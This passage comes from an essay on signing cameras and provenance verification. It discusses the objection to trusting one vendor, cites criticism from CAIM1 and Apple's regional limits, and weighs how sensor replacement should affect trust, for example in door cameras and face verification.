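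Owners may also object to trusting a single company. In Engadget's *This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography*, Josh Cowell complains that rival systems require "blind faith" in a closed ecosystem. His start-up, CAIM1, is developing a competing signing camera around a security chip whose design outsiders can inspect. Despite that commercial interest, his criticism is fair for a system in which one company makes the sensor, certifies its key, processes the picture and signs the result. Access can also depend on that company. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that at launch Apple's photo verification feature was unavailable in China and iPhones in the EU could not capture reference images.

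A manufacturer can reduce these drawbacks by letting a device keep working after its sensor is replaced, even if the device can no longer prove where its data came from. A phone with a replacement sensor can still take ordinary photographs. A door camera with one can still show its owner who is outside, but the backend does not unlock the door based on its images.

A person detector that controls the lights could let its owner approve a new sensor by pressing a button inside the case, because the owner gains nothing by feeding it false data. The same button would defeat remote face verification, because an attacker could use it to approve an HDMI adapter as the sensor. For face verification, somebody other than the owner has to approve the new sensor. That could be an independent repairer with the authority to issue certificates, if the manufacturer or a regulator allows it.
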